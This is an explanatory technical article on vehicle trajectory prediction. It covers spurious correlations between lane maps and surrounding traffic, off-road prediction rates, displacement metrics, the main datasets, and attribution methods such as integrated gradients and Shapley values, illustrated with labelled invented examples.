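# Spurious correlations between lane layout and surrounding traffic in vehicle trajectory prediction, and off-road predictions

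## What do trajectory predictors take in, and what is an off-road prediction?

Vehicle trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, means estimating where the vehicles around a self-driving car will go over the next few seconds. In the usual design, perception software detects other road users and places them on a map, a predictor estimates their future movement, and planning software picks a path for the car that avoids them. In some newer systems, a single network is trained to go from sensor data straight to a planned path. Yao (2026) points out in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* that the competitive systems of this kind typically still include motion prediction as an explicit intermediate step.

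Early predictors extended a vehicle's current speed and heading, or followed hand-written rules about lanes. Current ones are mostly neural networks that learn from recorded traffic. They are not given the rule that cars stay on roads, so they have to learn it from examples in which the road, the other cars and the vehicle's own past motion nearly always point to the same path. A network can therefore predict well without learning that the road constrains the vehicle, and on an unfamiliar layout it may predict a path over the kerb. Whether predictors do this and whether their use of the surrounding traffic is the reason are separate questions.

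### Inputs and outputs

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, write the task as

$$z = g(h, S, a)$$

where $z$ is the future path of one vehicle, the target vehicle. The motion history $h$ is the target vehicle's own past positions, usually over one to five seconds. $S$ is the lane layout, $a$ is the past motion of the surrounding vehicles, and $g$ is the predictor. Most datasets record ten positions per second, so a three-second path is a list of 30 points.

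Only $S$ describes the road directly, but $h$ and $a$ also contain a lot of information about it. A vehicle that has begun to turn is probably on a bend, and a line of cars curving left ahead of it shows the lane's shape almost as well as the map does. The line of cars can become a proxy cue, an input that a model uses in place of another because the two carry the same information in training.

There are two common ways to feed the lane layout to a network. The older way is to draw the lanes, drivable surface and vehicles as a picture from above, then extract features with a convolutional network, the kind built for photographs. This takes a lot of memory and limits the field of view. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also notes that turning a scene into pixels can lose information about how the lanes connect. Most recent predictors take the map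 as vectors instead. Each lane becomes a polyline, a chain of short straight segments with known end points, and may carry labels such as its turn direction and links to the lanes before and after it. The predictor described in *TrajFlow* (2025), for example, takes in 768 polylines per scene.

To combine lanes and vehicles, the network first turns each lane piece and each vehicle's past motion into a list of numbers. An attention layer scores how relevant every other element is to the target vehicle, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to sum the elements' numbers. In a graph network, information travels along links between elements, for instance from one lane to the next or from a lane to the vehicles on it. Many predictors use both. LaneGCN, which Bahari and colleagues used for most of their tests, builds a graph of the lanes and then applies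 attention.

Standard training sets all these weights by reducing the distance between predicted and recorded paths, which does not guarantee that lanes receive much weight. If lanes and traffic carry the same information in the recordings, weight on either lowers the error about equally well. The model can then learn a spurious correlation, a statistical link that helps in training but fails when conditions change because it is not the mechanism that produces the outcome.

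### Why there are several paths

The same past motion can lead to different future paths. A car nearing a junction may turn or go straight, and its last two seconds of motion are often not enough to tell which. A single predicted path can fall between these options and may cut across the corner. Predictors therefore usually output several paths, commonly six, and many assign a probability to each.

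The recordings contain only one of these futures, the one that happened. Predictors are therefore usually trained with a "winner takes all" method, which compares all the predicted paths with the recorded one and corrects only the closest. This lets the paths spread out over different manoeuvres, but Rahimi and Alahi (2024) argue in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* that it also leaves the other paths in that scene uncorrected, even if they cross a pavement. They illustrate this with Wayformer, a strong predictor from the period, whose output at one intersection includes paths that leave the road and paths that run against the traffic.

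### Distance from the truth

The standard scores measure how far a predicted path lies from the recorded one. With $z_t$ the predicted position at step $t$, $\hat{z}_t$ the recorded position and $T$ the number of steps, the average and final displacement errors are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert z_t-\hat{z}_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert z_T-\hat{z}_T\rVert.$$

For a predictor with $K$ paths, researchers report the error of the best path as minADE and minFDE. Definitions of minADE differ slightly: *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) picks the path with the smallest final error and reports its average error, while *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) takes the smallest average error directly. The miss rate is the share of scenes in which no path ends within a set distance of the true endpoint,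 usually 2 metres. *CAMNet* (2025) still uses these metrics, with one path and with six.

None of these scores depends on where the road is. Chang and colleagues give the average width of ordinary driving lanes as 3.84 metres in Miami and 3.97 metres in Pittsburgh, so half a lane is a little under 2 metres. If a car stays in the middle of its lane but the prediction ends 2 metres to the side, the predicted centre of the car is just over the lane boundary, in the next lane if there is one and beyond the kerb if there is not. The miss rate still counts this prediction as a hit. An error of 2 metres along the lane would mean only that a car at 36 km/h arrives a fifth of a second early or late.

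Some benchmarks distinguish sideways from lengthwise error. Ettinger and colleagues set a separate threshold for each, and both thresholds grow with speed and with how far ahead the prediction is. *SAGE* (2026), which covers paths through roadworks, counts a lane-level miss when the sideways error exceeds 1.83 metres, half the width of a 12-foot lane.

Averaging can also hide a path that ends off the road. Suppose 20 of 30 predicted points are exact and the last ten drift sideways in equal steps, ending 3 metres off. The ADE is 0.55 metres, which looks excellent, though the predicted path may end off the road. Scoring only the best of several paths ignores the others, and Chang and colleagues note that one good path with four bad ones scores the same as five good ones. Ettinger and colleagues show that minADE keeps improving simply because a predictor may submit more paths.

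A predictor with lower displacement error can still leave the road more often, as Chang and colleagues found when they compared two versions of a recurrent network. The first output a single path without using a map, and the second worked in coordinates along a lane centreline from the map. The version without the map had a lower average displacement error, 2.15 metres against 2.92, but it left the drivable area in 7% of scenes, against 2% for the version with the map.

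Their simplest baseline predicts that the target vehicle will continue in a straight line at its average recent velocity. Its predictions stayed on the drivable area in 88% of scenes, even though the scenes were selected for turns, junctions, lane changes and dense traffic. Over three seconds, a predictor can often stay on the road without any knowledge of the road, so a low off-road rate on ordinary recordings is weak evidence that it uses its map.

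### Counting off-road predictions

An off-road prediction is a predicted path with at least one point outside the area that the map marks as drivable. Bahari and colleagues measure these predictions with two rates. The hard off-road rate is the share of scenes with any off-road point. The soft off-road rate is the share of predicted points in each scene that are off-road, averaged over scenes.

Suppose a predictor outputs one path of 30 points in each of 10 scenes. Eight paths stay on the road, and the other two have 15 points each off it. The hard rate is 2 paths out of 10, or 20%, and the soft rate is 30 points out of 300, or 10%. If those two paths each had only one point off the road, the hard rate would still be 20%, but the soft rate would drop to 0.7%. The hard rate therefore measures how often a predictor fails, and the soft rate divided by the hard rate gives how much of the path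 is off the road, on average, when it does (here, half).

Papers count off-road predictions in different ways. *Integration Matters* (2026) reports a hard rate, but checks the four corners of the vehicle rather than its centre. This is much stricter, because a car 2.14 metres wide, the passenger-car width that *SAGE* uses, has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side of a 3.84-metre lane. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) uses "off-road rate" for the fraction of predicted positions outside the drivable area, which is the soft version. Chang and colleagues report drivable area compliance, the share of predicted paths that never leave the drivable area, which is the complement of the hard rate.

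The score also depends on which of the several predicted paths is scored. Bahari and colleagues score one path per scene. For LaneGCN, they use the most probable path. Their two other learned predictors don't output probabilities, so for those they use the path closest to the one the vehicle actually took. This selection is impossible on the road, where the actual path is not yet known.

Off-road rates also miss some bad predictions. Chang and colleagues define the drivable area as anywhere a vehicle can physically drive, legally or not, which may include the shoulder, so a predicted path into oncoming traffic counts as on-road. A prediction that the vehicle will barely move is unlikely to be off-road, so *SAGE* interprets its road-compliance measures together with displacement error.

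Map errors can also make a prediction count as off-road. The drivable area in the first Argoverse dataset is a grid of one-metre squares, too coarse to follow a kerb closely, and human annotators make mistakes. On unaltered scenes, where the hard rate was only 1 or 2%, Bahari and colleagues attributed more than 90% of the off-road predictions from their three learned predictors to errors in the drivable-area labels. Real drivers also leave the annotated area, and *CoverNet* (2019) removed those vehicles during dataset preparation. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which applies a stricter rule based on marked lanes, says 100% compliance is not the target, because people briefly leave their lane to pass a stopped truck and the mapped lanes do not always cover the full paved width.

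A hard rate of about 1% on ordinary scenes is thus close to the label noise, and a difference of half a percentage point between two predictors at that level means little. This noise is too small to account for a rate of 40 or 60%.

### The datasets

Five collections of recorded traffic supply most of the evidence.

**Argoverse 1**, from Chang and colleagues, holds 324,557 five-second sequences from Pittsburgh and Miami. The predictor gets two seconds of history and predicts the next three. The test sequences come from separate parts of the same two cities.

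**Argoverse 2** (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) has 250,000 scenarios from six US cities, each with five seconds of history and six seconds to predict. It stores drivable areas as polygons with corners recorded to the centimetre, instead of using the one-metre grid. The scenarios are split randomly between training and testing.

**nuScenes** is smaller, with 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. *nuScenes* (2019) stresses that its recordings from Boston and Singapore cover both right-hand and left-hand traffic. The prediction task is to forecast the next six seconds.

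**Waymo Open Motion**, from Ettinger and colleagues, contains more than 100,000 segments of 20 seconds from six US cities, covering about 1,750 km of road. Models predict eight seconds of motion from one second of history, the longest prediction of the five datasets. Its map represents lane centres and road edges as polylines.

**INTERACTION** differs from the other four datasets in its viewpoint. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used drones and fixed traffic cameras to film roundabouts, junctions and merges in several countries, so the data include every vehicle that might influence another. Its layouts are less varied, since the recordings come from eleven sites and, by Wilson and colleagues' count, cover about 2 km of distinct road. A common set-up, which *CogDrive* (2025) follows, is to predict three seconds from one second of history.

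### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a predictor might be trained on the straight avenues of one city and then used on the winding lanes of another. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a 2025 review, warns that performance can fall so sharply in such conditions that a model no longer gives reasonable output.

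Ordinary benchmark scores are weak evidence about this, because the test scenes come from the same cities as the training scenes and, in Argoverse 2, from a random split of the same pool. Researchers have to create the shift on purpose, either by training on one dataset and testing on another without further training, or by altering recorded scenes. The scene attack, for example, bends the road ahead of the target vehicle. Moving to a new city changes $h$, $S$ and $a$ together, so a higher off-road rate there shows that the predictor has failed but not which input caused the failure.

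## When is the link between lane layout and traffic spurious?

Lane layout and traffic usually agree because the layout influences how traffic moves. From this agreement, a predictor can learn patterns that hold on any road, but also patterns that hold only while the other cars are going the same way as the target vehicle. A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects, helps separate the two kinds of pattern.

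### The causal graph

*Beyond Patterns* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) draws one for vehicle trajectory prediction. In the notation used so far, arrows run from the lane layout $S$ to the target vehicle's motion history $h$, the motion of the surrounding vehicles $a$ and the target's future path $z$, because all these drivers steer to stay in their lanes. Arrows also run to $z$ from $h$, because a moving car can't change speed or direction instantly, and from $a$, because the target's driver has to respond when another vehicle brakes, fails to yield or blocks the lane.

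The graph omits the vehicles' effects on one another during the recorded history. It also omits the target driver's destination, which affects both $h$ and $z$ and is missing from the inputs. The destination matters most at a fork, where the layout allows two paths.

$S$ is a confounder of $a$ and $z$, meaning a common cause that makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose traffic is so light that no driver reacts to any other, so the arrow from $a$ to $z$ disappears. Cars on a left bend still all curve left, so $a$ still predicts $z$. The correlation now comes entirely from the road, through $a \leftarrow S \rightarrow z$, which statisticians call a backdoor path. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes the same problem in networks that plan the self-driving car's own path. The map and the other vehicles' motion are highly correlated inputs, partly because the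 map is a cause of the motion, so a network has difficulty learning what each contributes.

The usual remedy for a confounder is to compare cases in which it has the same value. Here this means holding the road fixed and seeing how the target's path changes with the traffic:

$$P(z \mid do(a)) = \sum_S P(z \mid a, S)\,P(S)$$

The term $do(a)$ means setting the traffic's motion from outside, so that the road no longer affects it. A predictor already receives $S$, so in principle it could learn $P(z \mid a, S)$. But to learn what a target vehicle does on a bend while its neighbours go straight, it needs recordings of that situation, which is rare in ordinary traffic.

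### Interaction, proxy cue and coincidence

A correlation between the surrounding vehicles and the target's future path can arise in three ways.

The link between lane layout and traffic can be a real interaction. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) defines a road user as causal if its presence would change how a human drives the self-driving car. This definition is hard to apply in some cases. If the first car in a queue of five brakes, the self-driving car behind the queue is eventually affected, but Roelofs and colleagues expected their human labellers to mark only the car directly in front. A predictor should use real interactions because they carry over to new roads, as when a stopped car blocks its lane on a bend just as it would on a straight.

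A predictor can also use surrounding vehicles as a proxy for the lane layout, for example by continuing the target along a leading car's track instead of using the map. This works as long as both cars follow the same lane. It fails when the leading car takes an exit or turns into a driveway but the target doesn't, and it is unavailable when there is no leading car.

A nearby car often provides two kinds of information. Its braking affects the target directly, while its sideways position is mostly evidence of where the lane runs. If deleting the car from a scene changes the prediction, the change alone doesn't show which kind of information the predictor lost.

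The target's own history can also be a proxy cue. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) applied a predictor with no map input to recordings from campus roads. In one turn, the target had already begun to change direction, and the predicted paths continued the turn. But history can only reveal a bend that the target has already entered. A car 30 metres ahead has already driven the stretch of road where the predictor must forecast the target's path, so surrounding traffic is the more useful substitute for the map.

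Third, the link may be a coincidence of where the data was recorded. *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (Liu, Cadei and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a correlation between how crowded a scene is and how sharply the target's path curves. Neither causes the other, but both depend on the surroundings. If the busiest junction in a dataset happens to have a tight right turn, a model may learn to predict a sharp right turn when there are many cars. In *CausalVAD*'s example, other vehicles in the training data brake mostly at intersections, so a planner may slow down at every intersection, even an empty one, or react slowly to braking elsewhere. *Human Trajectory Prediction via Counterfactual Analysis* (2021) describes a dataset with many left turns at crossroads, from which a model may learn to predict a left turn because there is a crossroads, ignoring the person's past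 motion.

A coincidence of this kind may not hold on the next street. A leading car follows its lane in every city, so the proxy cue is much more reliable, and whether it counts as spurious depends on the definition. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is non-causal and comes from chance or a common cause. In the paper's example, high tidal ranges and bright nights occur together because both depend on the moon. Brightening the night would not change the tides, but the correlation is stable enough to predict them.

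Traffic and the target's path are related in much the same way. If a road crew shifted the lane to the left, the target would follow it. If the neighbours all moved over one lane on the same road, the target would mostly carry on, except where a neighbour was now in its way. By the statistical definition, most of the correlation between the neighbours' curvature and the target's is therefore spurious everywhere.

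Bell and Wang found that machine-learning researchers rarely use this definition. They tend to object to a correlation when it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, differs from what a human would use or causes harm. A proxy cue fails on new data only where traffic and lane diverge, so it is a real regularity but an unsafe basis for prediction. It gives the right answer on nearly every road in the dataset, and those scenes don't show where it will fail.

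Surrounding traffic can also be a useful cue to the lane layout. At roadworks, the stored map may be out of date while the cars ahead are following the cones, and a predictor that took the layout only from its map would then be wrong. A well-designed predictor would infer the layout from traffic when there is reason to doubt the map, and otherwise follow the map.

### How much of the layout does traffic carry?

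Vehicle paths contain enough information to reconstruct lanes. *AutoGraph* (2023) used the paths of tracked vehicles in place of lane annotations to train a model that predicts how city lanes run and connect. The model performed similarly to a baseline trained on the true lane graphs.

In *MapATM*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) added vehicle paths to a network that draws a lane map from camera images. They trained part of the network to turn each vehicle's recent path into a rough pair of lane edges, by shifting the path half a lane width to either side. On nuScenes, this raised the average precision for lane dividers, a score for how many the network finds in the right place, by 4.6 points, or about 10%. It brought no gain for road boundaries, which Li and colleagues attribute to the weaker correlation between boundaries and vehicle paths. This is an important limit for off-road predictions,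 because the paths of cars that keep to their lanes show where the lanes run but much less about where the road ends. Li and colleagues also note that drivers drift, weave and straddle lanes. When other objects hid a lane line completely, adding the paths made the result slightly worse, because errors in the paths produced lines that weren't there.

The closest measurement for predictors comes from Liu, Cheng and Yang, in *Tracing the Influence of Predecessors on Trajectory Prediction*. They started from LAformer, an attention-based predictor that relies heavily on a detailed lane map. They replaced the part that matches the target vehicle to lanes with a module that identifies predecessors, which are surrounding vehicles in the same scene, usually a few seconds ahead, whose tracks the target may be about to follow.

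The module uses attention to give each neighbour a probability of being the predecessor, the one whose track the target will follow. The part of the network that outputs the paths then receives the two most probable predecessors and the target's own history. For training, Liu, Cheng and Yang label the correct predecessor at each future time step as the neighbour whose observed path lies closest to where the target went. A neighbour can therefore count as the true predecessor because it drove where the target later drove, even if the target's driver never noticed it, so in effect they deliberately trained the module to use a proxy cue.

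On nuScenes, with two seconds of history, they measured these errors, in metres, for the best of five and the best of ten paths:

| Input besides the vehicles' observed motion | minADE, 5 paths | minADE, 10 paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.57 | 1.32 |
| Predecessor module | 1.49 | 1.19 |
| Lane map | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| Lane map and predecessor module | 1.20 | 0.93 |

Liu, Cheng and Yang conclude that the predictor still performs well without a map, and it beats two earlier map-free predictors, whose five-path errors were 1.86 and 1.97 metres. But adding the map lowers the five-path error by 0.38 metres, while adding the predecessors lowers it by 0.08, about a fifth as much. With ten paths, the predecessors provide a third of the map's benefit. These shares probably understate how much information about the layout traffic carries in total, since the version in the first row also receives the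 surrounding vehicles' motion and may already get some of the layout from it.

Using three predecessors instead of two raised the final error of the best of ten predicted paths from 2.24 to 2.32 metres, which Liu, Cheng and Yang attribute to including less relevant vehicles. For targets with no suitable predecessor, the predictor relies on past motion instead.

Adding predecessors to the map did not improve accuracy, as one would expect if they mainly contribute the layout, which the map already contains. The equal errors in the last two rows do not show how much the combined version relies on each source. Displacement errors also do not measure how often any version's predictions left the road. In the example scenes, the version with neither map nor predecessors predicted a right turn across ground outside the lanes of an eight-arm junction. Adding predecessors brought the predictions closer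 to the true path, though some of the other predicted paths still did not fit the road.

Recorded traffic from other times can improve predictions made with a map. In *Aware of the History*, Zhong, Ni and colleagues (2022) gave predictors both the map and the tracks of vehicles that had previously driven through the target's current location. On Argoverse, the average displacement error of LaneGCN's single most likely prediction fell from 1.71 to 1.64 metres. One likely reason is that the tracks also reflect local habits, such as how fast people take corners. Where fewer than four tracks were available, the final error rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.36 metres. Stored tracks also become outdated when a road changes. Zhong and colleagues advise against using such data as the only reference where safety matters, since motion patterns at a location can change.

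### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Let $m$ be the curvature of the target's lane and $a$ the curvature of its neighbours' paths, a one-number summary of the traffic. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend, so it is zero on a straight road. A very simple model predicts the curvature $y$ of the target's future path as

$$\hat{y} = w_m m + w_a a.$$

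In every training scene the target follows its lane and so do its neighbours, which means $y = m = a$. The mean squared error is then

$$L = (1 - w_m - w_a)^2 \cdot \overline{m^2},$$

where $\overline{m^2}$ is the average of $m^2$ over the scenes. The error is zero whenever the two weights add up to one. Using only the map is one such solution, using only the neighbours is another, and there are infinitely many in between.

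Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight in small steps that lower the error. Because the two inputs are identical, both weights change by the same amount at each step. If both start at zero, they rise together and stop at 0.5 each. This is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 0.5, compared with 1 when the model uses the map alone. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, shows that gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm solution for linear models in general. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds that a small penalty on large weights leads to almost the same solution from any starting point.

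The target now reaches a fork that is not in the training data. The target's lane bends left with a radius of 60 metres and its neighbours go straight on, so $m = 1/60$ and $a = 0$. Over a distance $x$, a gentle bend of radius $R$ moves a lane sideways by about $x^2/2R$. After 30 metres, which takes three seconds at 36 km/h, the lane has moved $900/120 = 7.5$ metres. The model predicts half the true curvature, so its predicted path moves only 3.75 metres sideways, and the remaining 3.75-metre error is wider than a typical 3.5-metre lane.

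| Weight on lane | Weight on neighbours | Training error | Predicted sideways shift | Error at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 m | 0 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.75 m | 3.75 m |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.5 m | 6 m |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 m | 7.5 m |

With equal weights, the predicted point falls near the middle of the gap between the two branches, where there may be a kerb or a barrier. The model that only copies neighbouring vehicles makes a larger error, but its prediction stays on the road, in the wrong branch. The off-road rate therefore doesn't always rise as a model relies more on traffic.

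The split is even because the two inputs have the same scale. If a network represents the neighbours' curvature with numbers twice as large, the same training gives the neighbours 80% of the influence, as in the third row. Real predictors are non-linear, output several paths and can weigh their inputs differently in each scene. The example shows that a model with no training error can fail this way, but it doesn't show how often real predictors do.

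### Which data would tell the models apart?

All four models in the table have zero training error, so training error can't be used to identify the one that follows the lane. More scenes of the same kind don't distinguish the models either, nor do test scenes in which traffic and lane still agree. Chance details of training may then affect which solution a network learns. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliance on particular surrounding vehicles varies between training runs of the same predictor.

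In real recordings, unlike in the example, the inputs disagree slightly, and this shifts the weights. If the target follows the centre of its lane exactly while its neighbours wander, the error is lowest with all the weight on the map. But drivers often cut a bend in the same way, so the neighbours' tracks match the target's path better than the centreline does, and weight moves to traffic. Training therefore gives more weight to whichever input fits the recorded driving more closely, which may not be the input that still works when the layout changes.

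Testing on new streets removes some shortcuts. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a benchmark for networks that plan the car's own path from sensor data, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained new versions of the networks on data that kept training and test areas apart, then compared the old and new versions on scenes that neither had trained on. The new versions of three sensor-based networks scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, mainly because they left the road or came close to other objects more often. A baseline that uses no sensor data dropped by 1.5 points. For the network with the largest drop, the gap was 6.9 points where one of the old version's training drives had passed the same place in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The old versions had evidently memorised locations, which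 are another proxy cue for the layout.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) provides geographically separate splits for nuScenes and Argoverse 2. These splits prevent a predictor from relying on places seen in training, but it can still rely on surrounding traffic. Other cars still follow their lanes on a new street, so $m$ and $a$ still agree, and a predictor that copies the motion of nearby cars can do well.

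Only scenes where $m$ and $a$ differ can distinguish the models. The clearest natural examples are forks and exits where the target leaves the main stream of traffic. Bends without neighbouring vehicles also help if the model in the example treats missing neighbours as $a = 0$, because it then predicts half the bend there too. Such scenes barely affect an average score if they are rare. With one fork like this in every thousand scenes, the equal-weight model's 3.75-metre error would raise its average final displacement error by less than 4 millimetres.

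The recorded path also has to follow the lane on the map. At roadworks where the map is outdated, $m$ and $a$ also differ, but the target follows the traffic, so training on these scenes makes the model rely less on the map.

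## How much do predictors rely on the map?

Training error doesn't show how much a predictor relies on the map and how much on traffic, so researchers have applied attribution methods to trained predictors. These methods divide a model's output, or its accuracy, among its inputs. Two of them, integrated gradients and Shapley values, have produced opposite results, with the map ranked as the least important input in one study and the most important in another.

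### Integrated gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to an input measures how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. It is a poor measure of the input's importance when the output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

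Their method, integrated gradients, avoids this by collecting gradients along a route. The user first chooses a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for missing information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$, changing all the inputs together, and computes the gradients of the output $F$ at points along the way. The score of input $i$ is its average gradient multiplied by the distance it moved:

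$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the whole change in output. In the linear model of the worked example, with a straight road and straight traffic as the baseline, the map's score is $w_m m$ and the neighbours' score is $w_a a$. On a training bend, where $m = a$, the map's score is 20% of the total for the model with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

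### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Here the players are the inputs, and each one gets the average change it makes when it joins a set of others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|C|}}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $C$ is a subset without input $i$, and $v(C)$ is the model's output or accuracy when it has only the inputs in $C$. The formula gives the same result as adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much $v$ changes when $i$ is added.

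Two inputs can be added in only two orders. In an invented example, a predictor's final error is 8 metres with neither map nor neighbours, 3 metres with the map alone, 4 metres with the neighbours alone and 2 metres with both. If the map is added first, it reduces the error by 5 metres and the neighbours then reduce it by 1. If the neighbours are added first, they reduce it by 4 metres and the map then reduces it by 2. The map's Shapley value is the average of 5 and 2, or 3.5 metres, and the neighbours' is the average of 1 and 4, or 2.5 metres. The two values add up to the full improvement of 6 metres.

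A simpler test, called leave-one-out, removes one input from the complete model and measures how much worse the predictions get. In this example it would attribute 2 metres of the improvement to the map and 1 metre to the neighbours, only half of the total, because the model can partly make up for losing one input by using the other. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows the same effect in simulations. Leave-one-out scores correctly identified the important input when the correlation between two inputs was 0.2, but that input's score shrank when the correlation was 0.8.

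### What correlation does to the scores

To compute $v(C)$, the user must choose what to give the model in place of a missing input. The user can substitute a baseline or randomly drawn value that ignores the other inputs. Alternatively, the user can infer the missing input from the remaining ones, which gives conditional Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two options give the same result only when the inputs are independent.

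For lanes and traffic, which are far from independent, the choice can decide the result. Here are the map's shares for the four linear models from the worked example, on a bend from the training data:

| Weight on lane | Weight on neighbours | Map's share, missing input set to "straight" | Map's share, missing input inferred from the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
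| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% |

In the last column, either input is enough to fill in the other, so any model predicts the bend correctly from either one, and each input gets half the credit. Conditional values therefore give the map the same credit in a model that follows only the map as in one that never uses it. They measure how much information the map carries rather than what the model does with it.

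The third column gives the right shares, but computing them requires showing the model a bend where the traffic goes straight, which no training scene contains. A linear model responds predictably to such a scene, but a neural network may not. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) warns that such substitutions force a model to extrapolate to combinations absent from its training data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) still considers this version useful for debugging, because it can separate correlated inputs and show which one the model depends on.

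Integrated gradients has a related problem. The gradient with respect to the map measures how the prediction changes when the map changes and the traffic input stays fixed. As in the worked example, training does not determine that response when lane and traffic always agree. The method's split between map and traffic does describe the trained network, at least for small disagreements between lane and traffic, but it may not hold at a fork, where the disagreement is large.

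The split can also change from one training run to the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can reflect the individual model, stay stable under retraining and put every input in order. In 68% of the 77 public datasets in its survey, retraining with a different random seed could change which input ranked as most important. A ranking from one trained predictor is therefore weak evidence about other predictors, or even about the same predictor after retraining.

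### Training on one site and testing on another

*Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* (Lu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to use attribution to explain failures on new roads. It studied VectorNet, one of the first predictors to take both the lanes and the vehicles' past motion as polylines. VectorNet summarises each polyline separately, uses attention to relate them all to the target vehicle, then predicts that vehicle's path.

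They trained a separate copy of the model on each of six sites from the INTERACTION dataset and tested each one on all six. Each copy predicted three seconds of motion from one second of history. A prediction was a miss if its last point was off by more than 1 metre sideways, or by more than a threshold lengthwise that grew with speed from 1 to 2 metres.

| Training site | Training cases | Misses at the same site | Misses at the other five sites, average |
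|---|---|---|---|
| Expressway on-ramp, China | 76,439 | 6% | 65% |
| Expressway mainline, China | 45,618 | 10% | 79% |
| Roundabout, Germany | 10,839 | 46% | 58% |
| Roundabout, US | 99,964 | 21% | 44% |
| Intersection GL, US | 127,567 | 27% | 60% |
| Intersection MA, US | 48,784 | 20% | 56% |

Every copy did worse on sets other than the one it was trained on, but new lane layouts are only part of the reason. The two expressway sets share a map and differ in where on it the vehicles drive, yet the copy trained on the mainline still missed 72% of the time on the ramp. The amount of training data also matters. The German roundabout copy had about a tenth as many training cases as the US roundabout copy, and it missed slightly more often even at the German site (46% against 43%).

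The displacement errors are less useful than the miss rates. At intersection GL, the copy trained there has a reported final error of 0.06 metres, which is too low to be an ordinary average when 27% of its predictions are at least a metre off. The paper's formula takes a minimum over the cases in a batch, which would explain the mismatch.

### History, traffic and map in VectorNet

Lu and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out what the copies relied on. They attributed the prediction's accuracy, measured as the negative of its mean squared error, because a predicted path is not a single number. Their baseline used random noise for positions, speeds and headings, and zeros only for labels such as the polyline type. An all-zero baseline would have been misleading, because a speed of zero means that a car has stopped.

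The copies with the highest and lowest average miss rates had trained on the expressway mainline and the US roundabout. The two were compared at intersection GL, where neither had trained.

| Trained on | Target's own history | Surrounding vehicles | Map | Misses at this intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressway mainline | 68% | 28% | 4% | 89% |
| Roundabout | 58% | 26% | 16% | 53% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the expressway copy learned to follow the surrounding vehicles and its target's past track, and that its low accuracy comes from giving the map so little weight. The figures fit the claim about the map better than the one about surrounding vehicles. In the roundabout copy, the map's share is 12 points higher, the share of the target's own history is 10 points lower, and the surrounding vehicles' share is only 2 points lower. If following the traffic explained why the expressway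 copy is less accurate, the surrounding vehicles' share should differ much more between the two copies.

A more likely explanation is that, on an expressway mainline, a vehicle's past motion is enough to show where it is going, so a predictor gains little from learning to use the map. In a roundabout, one second of past motion doesn't show which exit the vehicle will take or how the lane curves on the way there.

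The low map share also may not have caused the misses. The expressway copy had less than half as much training data, and that data did not include some of the road markings at the intersection. Narrow training could have produced both the low share and the misses, and comparing two models cannot rule that out.

### Three kinds of failure

Lu and colleagues identify three typical failures from individual scenes. In the first, "ineffectiveness", the expressway copy gave high attribution to the stop lines and virtual lane lines at an intersection but still predicted badly, because it had not learned what those lines mean. High attribution to the map thus doesn't guarantee that a predictor follows it. The paper acknowledges that the method can show whether a model gives weight to a relevant input, but not what the model infers from it.

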